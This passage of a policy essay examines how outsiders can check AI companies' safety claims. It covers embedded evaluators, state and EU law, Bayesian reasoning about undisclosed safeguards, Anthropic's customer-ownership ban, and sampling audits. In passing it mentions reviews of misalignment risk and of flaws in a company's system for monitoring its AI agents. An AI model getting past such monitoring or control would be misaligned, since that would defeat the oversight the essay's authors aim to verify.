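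Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access", and critics think the November agreements fall short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. If B could choose which engineers an assessor met, it could leave out anyone who knew about the gap at the cloud partner.

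In a pilot review, external evaluators with inside access found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Anthropic's policy provides for external review of its risk reports and a yearly third-party check on whether the company followed its own procedures. The yearly check could show that the right people approved a safeguard, but not that the safeguard worked. External review can also involve very different kinds of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR under terms agreed before the October announcement. They worked only from Anthropic's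 internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

Another METR project comes closer to what a dispute between rivals would need. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. An examiner who asks the same questions at each company can compare the companies without showing any of them another's secrets. That would also avoid some of the antitrust problems that arise when rivals exchange information directly. The companies took part voluntarily, and the project covered misbehaviour by AI agents, not filters on customers' requests.

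### When METR checked Anthropic's account

METR's work on Anthropic's August risk report is the clearest case so far of inside access correcting a company's public account, though it concerned the pace of Anthropic's research rather than a safeguard. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

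METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

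METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that catastrophic risk from the models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though it cited what it expected from future models.

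A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, so the public sentence could have been literally true. METR mainly corrected how certain it sounded. A company could mislead readers about a safeguard in the same way, by writing that its filter "blocks dangerous requests" when its internal report lists doubts about disguised ones. Outsiders would see a true sentence and have no way to learn about the doubts.

METR's access came with limits on what it could publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and included a table showing which important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the evaluators spent 11 weeks on the work, and their best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models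 about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Readers can't check how METR reached that figure from the redacted evidence and have to rely on its judgement.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that he argued the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Companies can make a similar argument about safeguards, because the evidence that a filter works includes the attacks that still get through. A public audit summary will therefore often omit the details a sceptical rival would most want to see.

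METR (2026) had already questioned Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Inspection is useful partly because a company can improve its account before or after the examiner publishes.

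### What the law adds

California's SB 53 gives some public claims about safeguards legal force. A large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reduces catastrophic risks, protects its unreleased model weights and uses outside assessors. The company must also publish a report with each new model. It can redact both documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full versions for five years.

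The law also prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its own models, how it manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but a company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. One maximum fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue that brings a company under this part of the law, and the damage to its reputation might cost it more.

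These rules would cover company B if it falsely claimed to have a filter against biological weapons. They would not cover a competitor that falsely claimed B had none, because the competitor's statement would be about another company's models. B might be able to sue over a false claim in an advertisement, but under a different law with its own conditions. SB 53 does not require an independent audit, so the attorney general would first have to find out that B's statement was false. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, and they may be the most likely source of that information.

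The European Union relies more on its regulator than on publication. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to describe their safeguards in a framework and in a report on each model, and to send both to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish summaries only if this is needed to assess or reduce risk, so a rival may see very little. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

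The AI Act itself applies whether or not a company signs. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, and it can test a model or appoint independent experts to test it. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model. The Commission is therefore one of the few bodies that could examine an unwilling company. But it has no duty to settle arguments between competitors, and it may never publish what it learns.

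### The proposals of autumn 2026

Amodei wants the United States to go further. His November essay outlines legislation based on five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), and measures to pace development at the frontier. The first three would help most in checking a safeguard. If the law required embedded evaluators, a developer under US jurisdiction could no longer keep them out, and a rival's claim about that developer would be easier to test.

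Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have already signed a White House agreement to undergo independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI described its four assessors as part of its commitments under the agreement, which it said included independent assessments of its safety controls. Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements suggest that companies can meet such a commitment while giving assessors very different amounts of access.

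A federal law could also remove existing duties. In the autumn, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi found it stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. thezvi also found it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. If a federal law replaced SB 53 without a similar rule against false statements, outsiders would have less reason to believe what a company publishes about its safeguards.

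There is no agreement on what a proper inspection involves. OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The claim "an independent party confirmed B's filter" would then have a fixed meaning. At present, a reader has to look up the examiner's scope, access and right to publish for each such claim.

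### Where inspection falls short

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own examiners. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and a company can pick one that focuses on other issues. METR's November findings are evidence against the worst version of this worry, because METR criticised a company that had given it access. Brundage and colleagues still want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking jobs with companies they have examined. From level 3 upwards, they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

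Small teams can also miss a lot. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of procedure. Krell works for a company that sells security services, but the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters supports his point. Six evaluators reading the most important documents might never have looked at the contractor platforms, which Anthropic had not treated as a source of risk in its February report.

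The agreements with METR and OpenAI's assessors mostly cover broad questions about AI systems escaping control, which is reasonable given the dangers. Six people would find it easier to check one specific claim. But a competitor who wants to know whether B's filter runs at its cloud partner needs an examiner assigned to check that, and B has no obligation to admit one.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, and they cite accounting standards as a precedent. Under those standards, an auditor who can't get enough evidence normally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, rather than concluding that the accounts are false. An examiner whom B had shut out could likewise report the refusal, but not that B has no filter. If a company never hires an auditor, there is no finding at all. Voluntary audits also put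 the companies that accept them at a disadvantage, because they bear the cost and publish their faults while the others do neither. Company A can prove that it has a filter by opening its own records, but it has no power to open B's records.

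## What it means when a company has published nothing

Suppose company B has refused every examiner, tests of its products have been inconclusive, and nobody can find a public document that mentions a filter against biological misuse. Customers, journalists and competitors still have to decide what to believe about B.

People who build scorecards usually treat an undisclosed safety measure as absent. Cloudflare, an internet security company that rates AI products, gives zero points for anything a firm hasn't disclosed publicly, "with no further assumptions or guesswork". The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, rated companies on an accord about AI in elections. Anthropic's letter to Senator Mark Warner covered seven of the accord's eight commitments but not the one on educating the public, so the Brennan Center marked that one "Commitment Not Met". In August 2026, the nonprofit Guidelight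 AI Standards used dozens of reports to grade five developers on their safety practices and gave none of them better than a C+, according to La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta*. A company graded this way can always answer that the graders missed whatever it doesn't publish.

A company that says it has an unpublished safety measure will sometimes be telling the truth. Z.ai, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that it monitored its staff's use of its models, though the institute had found no public plan for this. But a company that has no safeguards can say the same thing.

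### How far silence should lower confidence

Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks for evidence, that B has the filter. Let *d* be the chance that B would have disclosed the filter if it had one. Assume for now that no company claims a safeguard it lacks.

Imagine 1,000 companies like B, and let *p* be 0.5, so that 500 of them have the filter. If *d* is 0.9, then 450 of those 500 announce it and 50 keep quiet. The 500 companies without a filter are also silent. That makes 550 silent companies, of which 50 have the filter, or about 9 per cent. If *d* is only 0.3, then 350 of the 850 silent companies have the filter, or about 41 per cent. In general, the chance that a silent company has the safeguard is

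*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

Finding nothing published multiplies the odds that the safeguard exists by 1 − *d*, so the conclusion also depends on the starting odds. If nearly every company like B has a filter, so that *p* is 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1 before the search. If *d* is also 0.9, finding nothing reduces them to 0.9 to 1, and the filter is still about as likely to exist as not.

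OpenAI's rival clause requires the company to "rigorously confirm" that a competitor lacks comparable safeguards. Suppose that means being 95 per cent sure. If OpenAI starts from even odds that the rival has the safeguard, silence alone is enough only if *d*, the probability that a rival with the safeguard would mention it publicly, is about 0.95 or higher. If the starting odds are 9 to 1 that the rival has it, *d* must be above 0.99.

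*d* is also higher when someone asks the company a direct question, especially if the company answers the other questions. Anthropic's omission in its letter to Senator Warner is stronger evidence than if it had never replied, although Anthropic may just have considered the subject minor. The four companies that ignored the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey skipped every question, so their silence on any one safeguard is weak evidence about whether they have it.

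### When some companies overclaim

The assumption that companies never claim a safeguard they lack is too generous. Let *f* be the chance that a company without the safeguard claims it anyway. After a claim, the chance that the safeguard exists is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

After silence, it is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

With *p* at 0.5, the results are:

| Chance that a company with the safeguard says so (*d*) | Chance that a company without it claims it (*f*) | Safeguard exists, after a claim | Safeguard exists, after silence |
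|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 100% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 100% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% | 50% |

Overclaiming weakens a claim as evidence much more than it weakens silence. Across the first three rows, the probability that a company claiming the safeguard has it falls from 100% to 75%, while the figure for silence barely changes. The effect on claims is largest for safeguards that companies rarely mention. In the fifth row, 150 companies in every 1,000 truthfully claim the safeguard and 50 claim it falsely, so a quarter of the claims are wrong even though only one in ten companies without the safeguard claims to have it. In the last row, companies with and without the safeguard are equally likely to claim it, so neither a claim nor silence is evidence of whether a company has it.

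People can make false claims without lying. During the eleven months when Anthropic's bioweapons filters weren't running on its contractors' platforms, an employee could have said in good faith that the filters covered everyone who didn't have an exemption. The Future of Life Institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". That judgement is about executives' statements in general, so it doesn't give a value of *f* for any particular filter.

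A precise claim probably has a lower *f* than a vague one. If B writes that its filter was blocking requests in its chat app on 1 June, its engineers know whether that is true, and a tester might be able to refute it. B could more easily write "we have robust protections" without having a filter. California's ban on materially false statements about a developer's own handling of catastrophic risk should also lower *f*.

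Employees could expose a false claim, but their silence doesn't show that a claim is true, because some have signed non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company. A commenter on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that such agreements had probably kept well-informed people from speaking, which made the absence of criticism weaker evidence. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute said that Meta was undermining a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

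### How much companies leave out

If nobody overclaims, the share of companies that publish a safeguard is *p* × *d*, so a checker can't estimate *d* just by counting those companies.

Wang and colleagues, for instance, gave 16 companies an average of roughly 20 per cent for protecting model weights. The published record would be the same whether all 16 protected their weights and one in five said so, or only one in five protected them and all of those said so. Every silent company would have the protection in the first case and none would in the second, so a checker needs other evidence of which companies have the safeguard.

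Image watermarks are one of the few cases where such evidence exists. Rijsbosch and colleagues found invisible watermarks in eight image generators, only two of which had providers that disclosed them. That puts *d* at 0.25. With *p* at 0.5, there would be a 43 per cent chance that a silent provider watermarked its images. The sample is tiny (a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 65 per cent) and predates the EU's marking rule, which gives providers a reason to be more open. Still, this value of *d* is measured, and it is much closer to 0.3 than to 0.9.

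For filters on public products, *d* is probably much higher. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said their most powerful models might help extremists make biological weapons. A company that says this has to explain why it is selling the model anyway, and all four say that filters block the dangerous answers. If B had said the same about its model but never mentioned a filter, that would be strong evidence that it had none. If B had never discussed the danger, it would have less reason to mention a filter. Usage policies are even more likely to be public, because B can hardly expect customers to follow rules they haven't seen, though it may privately agree different rules with a government.

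The four companies also have to stop extremists from stealing their models, but they have good reason to say less about how they do this. A description of how model files are protected could help a thief. Staff who know how the company watches for insider threats can avoid being noticed, and customers who know what triggers a monitoring system can spread their requests over several accounts. These are better reasons for keeping a safeguard's details secret than for hiding that it exists. B can say that it monitors its staff's use of its models without saying what sets off an alarm. In a few cases, though, revealing that a safeguard exists can weaken it. For example, someone who knows that a text has a watermark can paraphrase the text to remove it.

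The July 2025 table in AI Lab Watch (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, gave Anthropic 68 per cent for boosting safety research, much of which companies do by publishing. For preparing to protect their models against the most capable attackers, it gave Anthropic 3 per cent, Google DeepMind 5 per cent, and the other five companies 0 per cent. Secrecy may explain some of that gap, but security of that standard is expensive, and the companies may not have had it.

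Internal testing can also go unrecorded. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) scored five companies on open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. All five got zero for the methods, time and model access they gave their own testers. Yet Anthropic did something very similar that summer when it let an automated tester choose its own approach to OpenAI's models. The zeros probably reflected the contents of the companies' safety frameworks, not everything their staff did.

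Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, recommended a post by Calvin French-Owen, who had just left OpenAI after a little over a year. French-Owen wrote that many people there were developing safety systems, mostly against practical risks such as self-harm, bioweapons and attempts to trick a model with hidden instructions. He added that most of the work "isn't published" and that OpenAI should do more to get it out. If "most" is taken literally, *d* is below 0.5. With even starting odds, there would then be at least a one-in-three chance that a given measure existed even if the company had published nothing about it. But French-Owen was describing one company in 2025, and "work" covers research as well as safeguards in use.

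Companies also differ in how much they disclose overall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on openness about their models and practices. DeepSeek got 32 and Alibaba 26, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Some leading companies scored lower than in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported that the industry was withholding key information. But the researchers had also made the questions harder that year, so the fall in scores may overstate the fall in openness. The differences between companies are more useful here, because silence about a safeguard is better evidence of its absence when the developer publishes a great deal than when the developer is xAI.

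### Why several scorecards may add nothing

Suppose five scorecards all give B a zero for its filter. Together they count as one piece of evidence, because all five reflect B's single decision not to publish. With *d* at 0.3, the chance that B has the filter is still 41 per cent. Multiplying the odds by 0.7 five times, once for each scorecard, would wrongly lower it to 14 per cent.

More scorecards help if the first researchers might have missed something. *d* is the chance that B would publish multiplied by the chance that the checker would find what B published. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that B would publish and a 70 per cent chance that a researcher would find a published document. Then *d* is 0.63, and after one failed search there is a 27 per cent chance that B has the filter. If a second researcher searches independently and also finds nothing, that chance falls to 15 per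 cent. Further searches can't bring it below 9 per cent, because B might have the filter and never have published anything about it.

Even the searches may not be independent, because two teams that put similar questions to similar tools tend to miss the same pages. Wang and colleagues used an AI search service to find documents, and Cloudflare collects them with automated crawlers and extracts the facts with AI.

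The same caution applies when a company gets credit for a safety measure. If company B falsely announces a filter, every scorecard that accepts company documents may record it, and B could then cite five favourable assessments that all rely on its own announcement. Agreement between rankings is weak confirmation for the same reason. Anthropic and OpenAI came out on top in the Future of Life Institute's index, in Guidelight's grades and in the scores from Wang and colleagues, but all three relied heavily on what companies had published, and these two publish a lot.

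A company's scores can also differ because scorecards measure different things. Microsoft met 22 of Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators, but about six months later it scored 3 per cent on AI Lab Watch, which emphasised preparation for catastrophic risks.

Evidence from outside B's website, such as a watermark detector's results, an inspection or a former employee's account, could show that B had a safeguard it never disclosed.

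### Whether silence should count against a company anyway

Some people think a company should lose points for silence even if it probably has the safeguard. A hospital can't rely on a filter it doesn't know about, and it won't notice if the company removes the filter. Brundage and colleagues describe frontier AI as becoming "critical societal infrastructure", and people who depend on infrastructure normally expect to know how its operators keep it safe. Partnership on AI observes that companies increasingly disclose information privately under voluntary commitments and recent laws, and argues that private disclosure can't by itself create trust or accountability.

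Scoring silence as zero also gives companies a reason to publish. Under the formula above, silence counts less against a more secretive company, so xAI gets more benefit of the doubt than a developer that publishes almost everything and leaves out one item. A flat zero removes this advantage. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them had now answered it, though few were interested at first. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and xAI answered the previous survey but not this one.

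One objection is that such a score measures disclosure, not safety. B could raise its score by publishing a page about its filter without making anyone safer, and too much detail on the page could help attackers. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models for download, and said its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. That may be a good reason for Mistral not to run its own filter, but a customer would still want to know that the model comes without one.

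Whether it is safe to treat silence as absence depends on the decision. A hospital choosing a supplier can do so, since it can ask Company B about the filter and go elsewhere if it gets no answer. Company A can't safely do so when deciding whether to relax its own filter, because the more secretive B is, the more likely A is to be wrong. If the odds that B has the filter start out even, and there is a 30 per cent chance that B would publish something about it if it did (*d* = 0.3), then after B's silence there is still a 41 per cent chance that it has the filter. That is too low for the hospital to count on the filter and much too high for A to assume that it doesn't exist.

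## Whether the count is complete: claims to be first or the only one

To find out whether company B has a filter, a customer only has to check company B. But the claim that company A is the only one with a filter is false if any other company has one, so verifying it means checking every company, not just a sample.

A claim to be the only company with a safeguard has to be true on the day someone makes it, and a claim to be the first has to be true on the day the company adopted the safeguard. The checker therefore also needs old versions of every company's documents. The survey of 50 image generators, for example, recorded which ones used watermarks at a single point in time, so it couldn't show which had started first.

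Old documents can be hard to date. OpenAI's help pages carry stamps such as "Updated: 3 days ago", which don't date a saved copy unless the person who saved it also noted the day. A company's terms may also rely on other documents. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) link to the previous version, but a separate Supported Regions Policy lists where customers may use the service, so a checker has to save both documents.

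Independent archives help, but they need to be used with care. ConductAtlas (2026) stores dated copies of companies' terms, including OpenAI's, but it publishes only selected clauses, and a language model writes summaries that no person checks. Its page on OpenAI's agreement lists no changes since it began saving copies, but elsewhere it records that OpenAI cut two words from the header of its business terms on 26 May 2026. The change was trivial, but anyone trying to date a rule would want to read the saved copies.

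### Amodei's claim about Chinese-controlled customers

In October 2026 Amodei answered Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed decisions by Anthropic that he thought conflicted with its concern for safety. Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company money. One item, as reprinted by thezvi, was that Anthropic was, as far as he knew, the "first, and still only" frontier company to restrict sales of AI services to companies controlled from China, including those operating through third countries. Chhabra (2025) had made a similar claim ten months earlier while testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic.

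The rule dates from 4 September 2025. Anthropic already barred customers in certain regions, including China, but companies from those regions still got access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of such a region, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force these owners to share data or work with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude's answers to train competing models, a technique called distillation.

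Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) wrongly said Anthropic's rule was the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI had told developers in mainland China and Hong Kong that it would take extra measures to block their access to its programming interface from 9 July 2024. A commentator quoted by the Daily Tribune (2025) was more careful, calling Anthropic's rule the first "formal, public prohibition of this kind" by a major US AI company. OpenAI had restricted customers by location, whereas Anthropic's new rule also restricted them by ownership.

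### What the other companies allow

The Future of Life Institute's nine companies are a reasonable starting list for the census. The three Chinese ones are very unlikely to refuse Chinese customers, which leaves five rivals to check besides the company making the claim.

OpenAI's position is the best documented. The trade clause in an older version of its *Business Terms*, which matches the wording of the company's archived terms of November 2023, bars use in countries under a US embargo and by anyone with whom trade law prohibits or restricts dealings. The clause has no general rule about Chinese ownership, but it could exclude a few Chinese-owned customers because US sanctions extend to companies at least half owned by a sanctioned party. In December 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* still tied access to the customer's location and the country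 of the payment method. OpenAI's list of supported places includes Singapore but not China or Hong Kong.

These pages alone couldn't rule out an ownership rule elsewhere. OpenAI and Google have confirmed selling to the kind of customer Anthropic excludes, which is stronger evidence. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies told the Financial Times they supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms accused of ties to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal.

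| Developer | Chinese-owned customers outside China | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Banned if more than 50% owned from an unsupported region | In force from September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Allows "certain companies" in supported countries | July 2026 |
| Google | Can buy in Singapore and Hong Kong under its usual terms | July 2026 |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Are Chinese companies themselves | Not needed |
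| Meta, xAI, Mistral | Not established | None |

The census therefore supports a narrower claim than Amodei's: Anthropic has published a ban on Chinese-controlled customers in any country since September 2025, and in July 2026 its two largest rivals had no such ban. "Only" is probably true as well, but confirming it requires checking the terms of Meta, xAI and Mistral. Those terms should be enough to settle it, since a company can hardly enforce a rule on customers without telling them about it. A ban on buying Mistral's services wouldn't stop anyone from getting the models it releases for download.

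The claim to be "first" is a little less certain. OpenAI's older terms support it, and so does the fact that Google was selling to these subsidiaries ten months after Anthropic banned them. Google could have had a ban before September 2025 and dropped it. That seems unlikely, but only its archived terms would rule it out.

The word "restrict" is the weakest part of Amodei's claim. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it allows some Chinese-owned companies to use its models in places where it can apply security measures and watch for misuse. If OpenAI turns others away, it also restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, so Amodei's claim would be easier to defend if he had used "ban" instead.

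The answer can also depend on which company's service the claim covers. When OpenAI blocked developers in Hong Kong in 2024, Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to eligible customers there, using copies that ran outside the territory. The claim that OpenAI's models were unavailable in Hong Kong was therefore true of OpenAI's own interface but not of Microsoft's.

### Having the rule and enforcing it

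A company can have a rule and fail to enforce it, or announce a filter and not run it everywhere. According to the Free Press Journal, the Financial Times found in July 2026 that Chinese companies, including Ant Financial, had gained access to Claude through overseas subsidiaries, cloud providers and other workarounds. Anthropic acknowledged that enforcement was difficult and announced measures to close some loopholes.

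The month before, Anthropic had told Congress that it believed Alibaba had created about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 1,150 per account. Alibaba didn't comment. In September 2026, a year after the ban, Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot has denied that the improvements in one of its models came from distillation.

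Anthropic's revised policy took effect on 12 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that some users lost their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude. The rule depends on where people live and who owns their company, and a passport shows neither. If these reports are accurate, Anthropic may be shutting out some people its rule allows and letting in others it bans.

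Amodei's claim is about having the restriction, so none of this evidence refutes it, though this evidence would refute a claim that Chinese-controlled companies can't use Claude. A company with no ownership rule can also act against such customers. In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba after detecting suspected distillation, and reported the matter to the US government. Anthropic was also trying to stop Alibaba from copying its models around the same time, but only Anthropic had a rule against Alibaba as a customer.

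### How the group changes the count

Counts of AI developers with published safety frameworks vary with who does the counting. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Two months earlier, Williams and colleagues had counted thirteen organisations by including Shanghai AI Lab. METR may have left it off a list of companies because it is a state-backed research institute, so the two counts could both be right.

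METR also recorded which of nine elements each framework contained. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, but only seven commit to testing that tries to bring out a model's full abilities. Nine state conditions for halting a release and eight state conditions for halting development. Six state both kinds of condition, and eleven, all but Cohere's, state at least one. The number of companies that have promised to stop if things go wrong could therefore be correctly given as six, eight, nine or eleven, depending on which conditions are counted.

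By December 2026 METR's list was a year old, and Anthropic and Meta had both weakened their commitments to stop. METR credited the third version of Google DeepMind's framework with conditions for halting development, but the Future of Life Institute found that this version had dropped the commitment to do so. The two organisations may have used different rules for what counts as a commitment. Removing all three companies from the list would leave five of the original eight.

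The number of organisations that have ever published a framework is easier to update. It can't fall, so it is still at least thirteen. The number of frameworks in force is harder to establish, because a company that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code may have a framework that only the regulator has seen.

Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which thezvi cites as evidence that a company may prepare one document for the law and another "for real". Anthropic therefore adds one to a count of companies but two to a count of documents. Calvin's list of complaints also accused Anthropic of being the first company to create a weaker alternative framework of this kind. Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility. Checking Calvin's claim, like checking Amodei's, requires a list of every developer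 subject to the law and the date of each document.

### Checking 40 surfaces

A checker who can't examine everything may have to rely on a sample. Suppose company B now offers its model on 40 deployment surfaces, including apps, programming interfaces and cloud regions, and says its filter runs on all of them. In fact, four of them don't have the filter, and an auditor checks 21 surfaces at random.

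The auditor misses the problem only if all four unfiltered surfaces are among the 19 left unchecked. The chance that one particular unfiltered surface is among them is 19/40. Given that, the chance for the next is 18/39, and so on:

19/40 × 18/39 × 17/38 × 16/37 ≈ 0.042.

So the auditor has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. In general, if *k* of *N* surfaces lack the filter and the auditor checks *n*, the chance of missing them all is C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The number of checks needed rises steeply as the gaps become rarer:

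| Surfaces without the filter, out of 40 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 21 |
| 2 | 31 |
| 1 | 38 |

If only one of the 40 surfaces lacks the filter, the auditor has to check 38 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding it, and might as well check the last two. A sample can support the claim that B's filter runs on most surfaces, but it can't give much support to the claim that it runs on all of them. The same arithmetic applies to a search for the one company that would refute an "only" claim.

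These figures also assume that the auditor chooses at random. An auditor who checks the 21 surfaces where it is easiest to open an account may miss a cloud partner in another country, where a gap is more likely. And the auditor can sample only from surfaces on the list. Anthropic had not treated its contractor platforms as a risk, and the bioweapons filters there were off for eleven months. If B's list had left out a platform like that, checking all 40 surfaces would still have missed it.

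### Correct lists and complete lists

Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar problem. A country that accepts full inspections gives the International Atomic Energy Agency a declaration of its nuclear material. The declaration is *correct* if everything on it exists in the stated form and amount, and *complete* if it omits nothing that belongs there. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the declared sites and measuring the material. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq were checking declared material while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme elsewhere.

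South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and submitted its declaration that autumn. The agency's member states asked it to check that the declaration was complete. The inspectors couldn't search the whole country for hidden uranium, so they studied the operating records of the plant that had enriched South Africa's uranium, estimated how much weapons-grade material it could have produced, and compared this with the declared stock. The two figures differed at first, and the inspectors had to do more work on the records and the plant's waste to explain why.

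In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency added weapons specialists to its team, which examined the dismantling records and visited the former programme's sites. That September, the agency reported finding nothing to suggest that the declaration was incomplete or that the weapons programme had not ended.

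The declaration listed nuclear material, including uranium from the dismantled weapons, but did not say what the material had been used for. It could therefore be a complete list and still omit what most people would have wanted to know, that some of the uranium had been used in weapons. The agency also depended on unusual cooperation, since South Africa let the inspectors go well beyond its declared sites.

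An auditor at company B could do the same by comparing the computing power B uses to run its models with the amount its listed surfaces use. A large gap would suggest an unlisted surface. No outsider can do this for every developer, so a list of frontier companies drawn from public rankings may omit one that keeps its best model for internal use. Anyone who claims to be the only one with a safeguard should at least state which list they used.

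### Whether rivals copy Anthropic

Amodei's "race to the top" is a more ambitious claim because it concerns why other companies adopt a practice after Anthropic does. Besides recruits, he credits customers, the media and published research that others can use. He thinks the effect is stronger when Anthropic leads the field but still works when Anthropic doesn't. He also says people underestimate the effect because it happens implicitly, which also makes it hard to check.

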